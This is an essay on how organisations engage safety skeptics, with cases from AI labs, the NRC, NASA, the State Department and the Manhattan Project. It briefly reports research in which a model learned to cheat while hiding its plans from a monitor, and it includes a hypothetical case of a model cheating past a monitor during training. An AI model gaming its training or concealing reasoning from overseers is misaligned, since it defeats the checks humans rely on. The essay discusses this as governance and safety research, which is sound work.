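OpenAI has made much the same argument for spreading out its safety work since 2024. In July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was about to leave, the company moved its safety teams into its research division, under Mia Glaese. According to The Next Web, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

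Chen's argument is serious because a safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can object while the model is still easy to change, whereas someone who first sees it a week before launch can only ask for a delay. Critics reply that a safety team inside the research division is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. Safety researchers can gain influence over many small decisions while losing the power to stop a big one.

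The Superalignment team's later moves give OpenAI's argument mixed support. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The team's December 2023 paper had twelve authors, at least seven of whom had left by the end of August 2024, including two whom OpenAI had dismissed over an alleged leak. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work after him, but Schulman wrote that a lack of support was not his reason for leaving.

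Bowen Baker, another of the twelve, stayed. In 2025 he was the lead author of a paper in which OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and the model learned to cheat without writing them down. That behaviour is close to what worried the skeptics of late 2026, so at least one important line of research survived the dissolution, and it probably benefited from access to OpenAI's newest models. Outsiders can't tell whether safety research as a whole grew or shrank. The 20% promise had given them a figure to check, but it applied to a team that no longer existed.

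It is also unclear whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had done so at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as part of what the company called streamlining. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper and the company agree on the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams handle biological and cyber risks separately and report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed to work on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

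Specialists may well judge their own subjects better under this arrangement. But some dangers involve several subjects, such as when a model uses its hacking skills to escape and then improves itself. Jain may now be the first person whose job covers all the subjects involved.

Heidecke, Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, who had all led safety or ethics work, left OpenAI that summer. Their departures make it harder to believe that the reorganisation strengthened safety work, but they don't rule it out. Several commercial executives also left, and a source told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026) that people saw the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

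### Yann LeCun at Meta

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, argued for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He was not worried that they would end humanity, and Goldman lists him among the researchers who consider that fear overhyped.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a language model that disappointed many developers. In June it agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In July Meta appointed another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, as chief scientist of Wang's new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun said that his role as chief scientist of FAIR was unchanged. Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October, some of them at FAIR, and in November LeCun announced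 that he was leaving to start a company to pursue a different approach.

Meta may have changed LeCun's reporting line because he doubted language models, but this is only an inference. The reorganisation affected the whole AI division, and the poor reception of Llama 4 was reason enough to reorganise it. LeCun gave the inference some support in early 2026, when he told the Financial Times that people at Meta would probably prefer him not to call language models a dead end. But Meta had employed him for twelve years while he said such things, and he kept his title until he left.

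A company can sensibly move someone who doubts its technical approach off the main project. Meta could fund both language models and LeCun's alternative and see which worked better. A company can't handle doubts about safety this way, because the project continues while the skeptic works elsewhere, and it may cause harm before anyone learns who was right.

### When does a transfer count as retaliation?

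In 1997 the Burlington Northern railway hired Sheila White as a track labourer at its Tennessee yard, where she was the only woman in her department. Her manager soon assigned her to drive the forklift. In September she complained that her immediate supervisor had insulted her and told her women shouldn't work there. The company suspended the supervisor for ten days. It also took White off the forklift and put her back on ordinary track work, explaining that a "more senior man" should have the easier and cleaner job. In December it suspended her without pay for insubordination. It later found that she had not been insubordinate, reinstated her and paid her for the 37 days she had missed.

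In *Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006), the US Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict that the railway had retaliated against White by moving her from forklift work to track work and by suspending her. The jury had awarded her $43,500. Burlington argued that the change of duties couldn't count as retaliation because both jobs fell within the same job description. The Court rejected that argument and ruled that an employer's action is serious enough to be retaliation if it might well discourage a reasonable worker from complaining. The jury had heard that track work was dirtier and harder, and that the men envied the forklift job, which required more qualifications.

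The test is whether the change would discourage people, so a change can meet it without reducing anyone's pay or title. The Supreme Court gave the example of a supervisor who doesn't invite an employee to lunch. This is normally trivial, but it could count if the lunch is a weekly training session that matters to the employee's career. A researcher whose manager stops inviting them to release reviews, or cuts off access to the newest model, could make a similar argument. A reassignment isn't automatically retaliation, though, and courts have to consider all the circumstances from the position of a reasonable employee.

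White sued under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, so her case doesn't itself protect someone who warns about an AI model. For other retaliation claims, California's courts have required that the employer's action materially affect the terms of employment, and harm to someone's prospects of promotion can be enough. The courts may read SB 53 the same way. The EU directive is more explicit and lists a transfer of duties among the forms of retaliation it prohibits.

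An employee must also show that the complaint led to the transfer, under the same rules of proof that apply to dismissals. Burlington didn't dispute its motive before the Supreme Court. Members of a dissolved team would usually find this much harder to prove, because the company also moved people who had never objected.

### What a transfer gains and what it loses

A transfer can be the best available outcome. The skeptic keeps an income without acting against their conscience, and the company keeps someone who knows the system and may notice something useful later. Two people who have argued for months may also do better work apart.

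Moving skeptics to other work risks leaving only believers in the project to make the decision. Kokotajlo warned Goldman that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside an AI company. Each skeptic's move increases the majority's share of the team, so the next doubt will seem a little less reasonable to the people who remain.

Suppose six people attend a release meeting, two of them skeptics. As in the earlier example, each skeptic objects to 60% of flawed models and 15% of sound ones. The four believers each object a third as often, to 20% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. If all six judge independently, about 7% of flawed models go unchallenged. If the company replaces the skeptics with two more believers, that share rises to 26%.

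The believers also hold up fewer sound models, 26% instead of 41%. If 5% of models are flawed and an unfixed flaw does 15 times as much harm as a pause, the two effects almost cancel out, and the expected loss per decision is about 0.49 with or without the skeptics. A manager who moves skeptics to release models faster therefore isn't necessarily being reckless.

It is different if a flaw does 150 times as much harm as a pause. Pausing only when someone objects then has an expected loss of 0.93 with the skeptics in the meeting and 2.25 without them. Silence has become less reassuring, because 1.8% of the models that nobody objects to are flawed, up from 0.6%. The manager would now do better to pause every time, but may not realise it, since the meetings have become so much smoother. (The rates are invented, and the example leaves out the way disagreement helps a group to discuss more of what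 it knows.)

### What would make a transfer fair?

A transfer is fair only if the skeptic consents, which means they could have refused and kept their job. Consent is easiest to recognise when the skeptic asked to move, but even then it may not be real, because a manager can make someone's work so unpleasant that they ask.

Skeptics who move over a safety concern should also keep enough access to follow what happens to their objection. The company may have good reason to withhold details of a model's design, but it can usually show them the results of tests that bear on the objection, so that they know whether to withdraw it.

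Somebody has to take over the skeptic's safety task, with the same time, computing power and right to object. The company should name that person before the move, because a task shared by several teams can easily go undone. Choosing a successor mainly for their optimism would defeat the purpose.

The company should keep a record of any objection it hasn't resolved. The record should state the claim in words the skeptic accepts, give management's answer, and specify the test result that would reopen the question. It should go to whoever approves the release. Without such a record, an objection can fail to reach the people making the decision even if the skeptics keep their old jobs, as happened before the Challenger launch.

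## How can a team engage its skeptics so that a decision can change?

Most teams already ask whether anyone has concerns, but asking is a formality if no answer could change the decision. Engaging skeptics in a way that could change it requires six things.

- A defined question. The two sides write down what they disagree about and which result would settle it. Nobody can establish in a fortnight whether a model is safe, but a team can find out whether its monitor catches nine cheats in ten.
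- Access to evidence. The skeptic and the reviewer can both read the logs and test results that bear on the question.
- A reviewer who does not own the project. People whose reputation depends on a launch tend to read an ambiguous result as permission, often without noticing.
- A written answer, with reasons. The skeptic can look for mistakes in it, and so can whoever takes over the project next year.
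- An appeal to someone above the person who decided.
- A decision that waits for the answer, when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Otherwise the reviewers may finish after the harm has happened.

A team can't do all this for every worry. Ordinary conversation should settle most disagreements, so the team can keep the formal route for the few important ones that remain.

### A nuclear regulator's procedure

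The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has two formal routes for staff who disagree with it. The NRC uses a Non-Concurrence Process for objections to a draft. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion against it. The NRC (2023) laid down the steps in a directive:

1. The employee normally talks to managers first. If that fails, the employee submits a form describing the agency's position, their own view, its importance for safety and what may happen if the agency doesn't adopt it. They can also nominate people to review it.
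2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days. The manager may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter by bringing the employee and the decision-maker together.
3. If they can't agree, the agency appoints a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, including one of the employee's nominees. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office and never the employee's immediate or second-line supervisor. As far as possible, the members had no part in forming the disputed position.
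4. The panel and the employee agree on a short summary of the issues. The panel then examines records, interviews people and reports within 75 business days. It should disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives.
5. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally decides within 30 business days and gives the employee written reasons. The panel's advice isn't binding.
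6. An employee, though not a contractor, can appeal within 15 business days. The agency's most senior staff official usually decides the appeal, within 60 business days of receiving the file, and there is no further appeal.

The deadlines are goals, and the agency can extend them. The NRC has also revised the programme to speed up cases, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, so some deadlines may have changed.

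This procedure has two safeguards that are stronger than those at most companies. The agreed summary keeps the panel from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked, and a nominee on the panel makes it harder to ignore the best evidence. Step 5 is the weakest point because the official who decides runs the office whose position is in dispute, though an appeal partly corrects for this.

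The other weakness is that the process is slow. Steps 2 to 5 can take 135 business days, or about six months, and filing an opinion doesn't by itself suspend the disputed position, although senior officials can act at once on an immediate danger. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case where this mattered. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for 10 days with a single generator. Its owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, the NRC approved both requests, and agency staff filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approvals. On the 2023 timetable, an answer could arrive four months after the 62 days had run out.

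Few people use the process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions in the ten years from 2004, though it makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. In one of them, Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the reactors should shut down until their owner had shown that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The process was still more than a ritual, because Peck received a reasoned answer that outsiders could read and criticise.

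Evidence from inside the agency is more worrying. For *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an NRC official interviewed managers, people who had filed objections and outside critics, and collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. Those he asked widely agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if, in theory, neither ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to express their views and receive a response. Hearing employees out is a reasonable courtesy, but a process that never changed a decision would not be engagement.

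A long run of rejections can reveal such a process. In the earlier worked example, about one objection in six was correct. If the same were true at a company whose reviewers upheld every correct objection, they would reject 20 in a row only about 3% of the time. So 20 straight rejections would suggest either that the company's skeptics are right less often than that or that its reviewers aren't really listening.

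### What happened to the people who objected

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an NRC survey in which about three-quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews after raising objections. Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion because they objected, and 25% reported verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

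These are the participants' own accounts, and unhappy objectors may have been more willing to answer. The magazine also reported that the agency's inspector general had substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews. But according to an internal study released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the inspector general confirmed in 2010 only that several people's ratings had fallen right after they objected, and couldn't establish that the objection was the cause.

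The same study found that about 62% of all employees in 2015 were willing to use one of the two processes. About 15% were not, and four-fifths of those feared negative consequences. A third of all employees thought that using the processes hurt a career, and half didn't know. But the share who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC had risen from 45% in 1998 to 77%. The study said the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a chilled workplace. David Lochbaum, who had requested the study's release, took it as evidence of a chilled workplace in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018).

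Under both readings, many people can be afraid to use a procedure that is good on paper. Harrison recommended an ombudsman, a neutral official who can help settle disputes informally, after finding that NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer all had one. He also wanted to make the outcomes of all cases more visible to staff, because the Food and Drug Administration's survey results had improved after it did so. Employees have some reason to trust the policy if they can see that a colleague objected, received a serious answer and still has a career.

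### NASA and the State Department

Under NASA's rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can come to agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or file a formal dissent. If they file, and if there is time, the two sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The next level of management then decides and records its reasons. NASA also has technical authorities, who are senior engineers and safety officials with a separate chain of command from the programme they check.

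The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for diplomats who disagree with foreign policy. A message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, who distribute it to senior officials and must reply to the sender.

| | NRC | NASA | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the objection | A panel from outside the dispute | The next level of management | The Secretary's policy advisers |
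| Who decides | Usually the head of the office that took the position | The next level of management | Whoever already controlled the policy |
| Appeal | One, usually to the top staff official | Level by level, up to the head of NASA | No formal appeal |
| Does the decision wait? | Not automatically | Not automatically | No |

The Dissent Channel is more a protected way to send objections than a way to review decisions. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, and his staff used it to protest their government's silence while Pakistan's army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger kept their policy and removed Blood from his post. In July 2021, 23 people at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan forces could soon collapse. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later told Congress that he had read and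 answered the cable, and that some of what it proposed was already under way. The Taliban took Kabul about a month after the message. It is hard to tell how much the warning changed, because nobody had defined a question that the reply had to answer.

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and it leaked helium. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. Some NASA engineers doubted this, because nobody fully understood why the thrusters had overheated or knew whether they would overheat again on the way down.

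NASA tested a thruster on the ground and brought in specialists from outside the programme. Managers asked for evidence that the return was safe, whereas managers before the Challenger launch had demanded proof that launching was unsafe. In August NASA decided to send Starliner back without its crew. The capsule landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. The safe landing doesn't show that the doubters were wrong, because a risky return can still succeed.

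The process worked as far as the decision went, but NASA was able to wait because the crew could stay safely on the station until another spacecraft collected them. In the investigation report that NASA published in February 2026, staff described shouting in meetings, and some said managers had dismissed views that didn't fit the outcome they wanted. Jared Isaacman, who by then ran NASA, said the failures of decision-making and leadership troubled him more than the faulty hardware. An organisation can reach a defensible decision and still make objecting so unpleasant that dissenters are less likely to do it again.

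### Methods for an ordinary meeting

A team lead can't set up an NRC panel, but several simpler methods are meant to bring out disagreement. The most familiar is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whether or not they believe the argument. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this with sincere dissent in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a personal-injury case, and one member argued a minority position either because they held it or because the experimenters had assigned it to them. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position.

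One explanation is that people treat an assigned objection as a performance. They answer it, feel thorough and keep their original opinion. A sincere colleague who won't give way makes them more uncomfortable, and the discomfort makes them think. But when Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments in 1990, he found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone. So a lead should invite a real skeptic to speak, but may still gain something by assigning the role if they can't find one.

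In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that the project has failed, and each person writes down why. This makes it normal to mention a weakness, since everybody has to. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and books and consultants have repeated the figure since.

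Klein's source, the 1989 paper *Back to the Future* by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, doesn't support that claim. The researchers asked people to explain events, then counted and classified the reasons they gave. People gave more reasons when they took the outcome as certain, and certainty seemed to matter more than whether the event was in the past or the future. But the researchers didn't check whether the reasons were correct, so the experiment can't show that anyone became better at predicting failure. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That is useful for an overconfident team, but lowering confidence doesn't by itself improve the plan.

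An anonymous poll is the easiest method, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In the hidden-profile experiments, many groups confirmed a mistake their members already shared, and a poll taken after a discussion may only do the same. The lead should therefore poll people beforehand, asking each for the probability that the model has a serious flaw and their best reason for that estimate. The reasons matter more than the average estimate, because one person may know something the others don't.

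Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small group. Before releasing its study, the NRC deleted the percentages for people who had filed objections, because there were so few of them that readers might have worked out who said what. If only one person in a team of six writes a long, worried answer, everybody may recognise who it was.

### Disagree and commit

Many technology companies expect people to argue before a decision and then carry it out wholeheartedly, a principle called "disagree and commit". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, recommended it in a letter to shareholders in 2017. He had doubted a proposed television series, told the team so, and approved it anyway because they were convinced. Similarly, NRC employees who file an opinion must still do the work that follows from the final decision.

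The principle makes sense because if the doubters work half-heartedly and the plan fails, nobody learns whether the plan or the work was at fault. A reversible decision is also an experiment, which may prove the skeptic right within weeks.

That rationale depends on being able to reverse the decision. Bezos had written a year earlier that a company should make irreversible decisions, which he called one-way doors, slowly and after much consultation. A disappointing television series is cheap to cancel. A company can also stop a training run and delete the model, but it can't undo an attack that the model carried out in the meantime. For a decision like that, asking a skeptic to commit before anyone has examined the claim suppresses the objection, even if the request is polite.

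Even when it is reasonable to ask a skeptic to commit to a decision, the commitment should cover their work and not their opinion. A skeptic can do their job properly, keep the objection on file and raise it again if new evidence appears. If a lead also asks for enthusiasm, some people will fake it, and the lead will find it harder to tell what the team believes.

### What the AI companies offer

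Frequent use of a company's internal hotline may be a better sign than infrequent use. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million internal reports from more than a thousand American public companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). After adjusting for size and other differences, they found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them over the next three years. A typical increase in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements.

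This is only a correlation. Companies that take complaints seriously probably receive more of them and also behave better in other ways, so a company couldn't expect to reduce lawsuits just by urging staff to file more reports. Most of the reports concerned ordinary misconduct, not catastrophic risk. Harrison's interviewees made a related point about the NRC, where the number of formal objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Still, the study is a strong reason not to treat a lack of hotline reports as good news.

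California now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, and some companies had one before the law. The October 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lets staff go to a manager, the legal or human resources teams, or an anonymous hotline. It forbids retaliation for good-faith reports and confirms that employees may contact government agencies. Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, has let staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if the report concerns that executive. Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation and describes how to report misconduct, but it isn't written for disputes about AI risk.

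These channels suit someone who thinks the company has broken a rule. They don't help much when a skeptic thinks the company is following inadequate rules, which is probably the more common complaint at a frontier project. A researcher who believes that a monitor no longer works has no violation to report if the company never promised that the monitor would work. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies also don't give the researcher a panel, an appeal on the merits or a right to have the release delayed.

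Outside assessors could provide a reviewer who doesn't own the project. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, and in November it signed longer agreements with METR and others. But METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from the pilot that it could share, and Anthropic's agreement excludes model architectures. An assessor with those limits could check whether a monitor catches cheating, but would struggle to evaluate the objection about architecture that Balesni and his colleagues had raised at OpenAI. Nothing made public about the agreements gives the assessors the power to delay a release.

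Independent raters have generally given the companies low marks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. One set of criteria covered whistleblowing, including whether a company had published its policy, how good the policy was and how the company was known to have treated people who spoke up. Only OpenAI had published its full policy. The institute's overall grades were C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and C- for Google DeepMind.

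*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published risk policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria cover risk management as a whole, but several gaps would matter to a skeptic. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. If nobody knows who can stop a release, or what results would require them to, a skeptic can't tell whom to persuade or what evidence to bring.

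The scores measure what companies have written down, so they could understate or overstate how careful a company is. Better policies are feasible, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for an imagined government project that would have to resolve concerns, not only record them. A surrogate would argue the case so that the person who raised it could stay anonymous. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The report also proposes a fast route to top leaders, modeled on an American intelligence system for urgent warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Nobody has tested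 the proposal, and a private company would have to adapt it, but the surrogate and the fast route would both need few resources.

### The tolerated objector

A team can also listen to a skeptic regularly and attentively without changing its decisions. James Thomson, a historian who had worked on East Asia policy in the State Department and the White House, described how this happened in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an April 1968 *Atlantic* article about why a government with so many doubters had kept escalating the war.

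One answer was what he called the domestication of dissenters. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, sincerely opposed the escalation. His colleagues encouraged him to act as their in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked him to state his case. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side, but the bombing continued. President Johnson used to greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

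This arrangement loses the advantage that Nemeth and her colleagues found in sincere dissent. Ball meant what he said, but once colleagues thought of objecting as his role, they could hear his objections as a performance. A nickname like "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" has the same effect, because people expect him to object to any bombing and learn nothing new when he objects to a particular one.

Thomson was a doubter himself, and he was partly guessing at how Ball and the others felt. A government can also weigh an argument fairly and reject it, and Johnson did question Ball at length in 1965 before sending more troops. What happens between meetings helps distinguish fair rejection from domestication. Ball's colleagues would have been engaging with him if someone had checked his predictions between meetings, or if they had agreed that a certain number of casualties without progress would mean he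 was right. A team has domesticated its dissenter if the skeptic gives the same speech every quarter and nobody has follow-up work to do.

### One objection from filing to decision

Suppose a company plans to start the next stage of a training run in five days. The model will practise long tasks with tools connected to the internet. A researcher on the team thinks the company should delay the stage.

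On day 1 the skeptic files a one-page objection. She has read 200 transcripts from a smaller run and found nine in which the model cheated. The monitor flagged only two of those nine. She says she will withdraw the objection if the monitor can catch 90% of such cheats.

On day 2 the company's safety officer, who doesn't report to the head of the project, pauses the tool stage. Other training continues, because a mistake there would be easier to reverse. The head of the project complains about the idle computers, and the officer records the complaint and the expected cost. The officer then appoints a security engineer from another division, an outside assessor and a colleague the researcher nominated.

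On day 3 the panel and both sides agree on the question. Engineers will plant 60 cheats like the ones she found, and the monitor must catch at least 54. A monitor that catches only 80% of such cheats would pass about 3% of the time, and everyone accepts that risk. They sign the page before anybody runs the test.

The monitor catches 41. On day 9 the safety officer extends the hold in writing and gives the monitoring team a week to improve the monitor. On day 15 they test it again with 60 new cheats, so that tuning it to the old ones gives no advantage, and it catches 57. The officer allows the stage to start and explains why.

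The researcher appeals, arguing that the model's own cheats may be subtler than the planted ones, which people wrote. Two board members hear her and the head of the project on day 18 and decide the next day that she is partly right. The stage can start, but each week staff who don't work on the project will read 200 random transcripts. If they find two or more cheats that the monitor missed, the stage will stop without another meeting. If the model cheats as often as before, the readers should find about one missed cheat every two weeks with a monitor that works as well on real cheats as on planted ones, and about seven a week with one that is no better than it was at the beginning.

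She still thinks the company should have waited longer. She does her assigned work, and her objection stays on file with the board members' answer. The stage starts on day 20, fifteen days late. The readers find one missed cheat in the first week and none in the second, so the run continues.

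## When should someone who shares the doubts side with the skeptics openly?

A lead or executive who privately agrees with a skeptic has to decide whether to say so, to whom, and how much risk to take. People faced this choice on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The project is an unusually good case to study because the government later declassified many of the doubters' letters and the officials' replies.

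### The doubters of the Manhattan Project

Many of the scientists who started the project did so because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he had the idea of a bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. After Germany overran Poland that September, he decided that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a weapon, and he began experiments in Liverpool.

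Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944. He saw how much effort the Americans needed and began to doubt that Germany could manage it, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, remarked over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

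The head of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in it, and the officer conceded that the file was worthless. But he still forbade Rotblat, under threat of arrest, to tell anyone why he was leaving, according to The New York Review of Books. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

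Rotblat may have been the only scientist to leave for that reason. CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to go on, although Germany was losing the war and Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. His departure didn't change that, because his colleagues didn't know why he had left.

In Chicago the doubters stayed and argued. Arthur Compton directed the project's work there. On 2 June 1945, less than a month after Germany surrendered, he told his staff the conclusions of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Nine days later, a committee of seven scientists under the physicist James Franck finished a report.

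Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argued mainly from consequences. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, so other nations might overcome the American lead in three or four years. If the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, nobody would trust it when it later proposed banning such weapons. They recommended demonstrating the bomb first on a desert or barren island, before representatives of other countries. If the government thought an international agreement unlikely, they saw reason to delay even the demonstration, so that the arms race would begin later.

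The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from spies, so the committee was right about the timing. That doesn't show that a demonstration would have prevented an arms race.

The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers were Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They told the committee that their colleagues disagreed about using the bomb, but added that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The quotation appears in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, a chemist who worked on the project at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later searched the archives to find out what had happened to a petition he signed there.

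Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, wrote the petition. In 1939 he had drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to develop atomic power. In the spring of 1945 he took his objections to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass them on to President Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

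The first version of Szilard's petition opposed any use of the bomb in the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it, according to a note to *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*. He then softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated the day after the first test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had received detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed it, including Szilard. The physicist Eugene Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where officers stopped people from circulating it. Gest counted at least 67 signatures on the Oak Ridge version, which asked for a demonstration, and about 152 on all the petitions in the file.

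As far as Gest could establish, Oppenheimer only persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, though some histories claim he banned it there. Decades later Teller told an interviewer he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of "the right intention". But in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) gave other reasons and didn't mention Oppenheimer. He wrote that Szilard's objections hadn't really convinced him, that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to show the public that another war would be fatal, and that scientists had no special right to say how the government used it. A letter from the time is usually better evidence than a memory from decades later, though Teller may have preferred not to name Oppenheimer in writing.

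Compton also had his Chicago staff polled that July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he included:

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way most likely to make Japan surrender quickly at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
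| Demonstrate it in America with Japanese representatives present, then give another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who served under Groves, added the first two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gest points out that the second and third rows add up to 72% who wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Both totals include the 69 people in the second row, and nobody asked them what they meant by a military demonstration. Some may have pictured an empty bay and others a naval base. But only 15% of those polled chose the option closest to what the government did.

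Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Nichols. On 25 July Nichols sent it on to Groves, with a letter claiming that the papers as a whole generally supported the plans for using the bomb. Groves's office delivered it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file, and Truman apparently never saw it. An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Captain Gordon Arneson explained in a memo for the files the next year that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to give their views through the four advisers.

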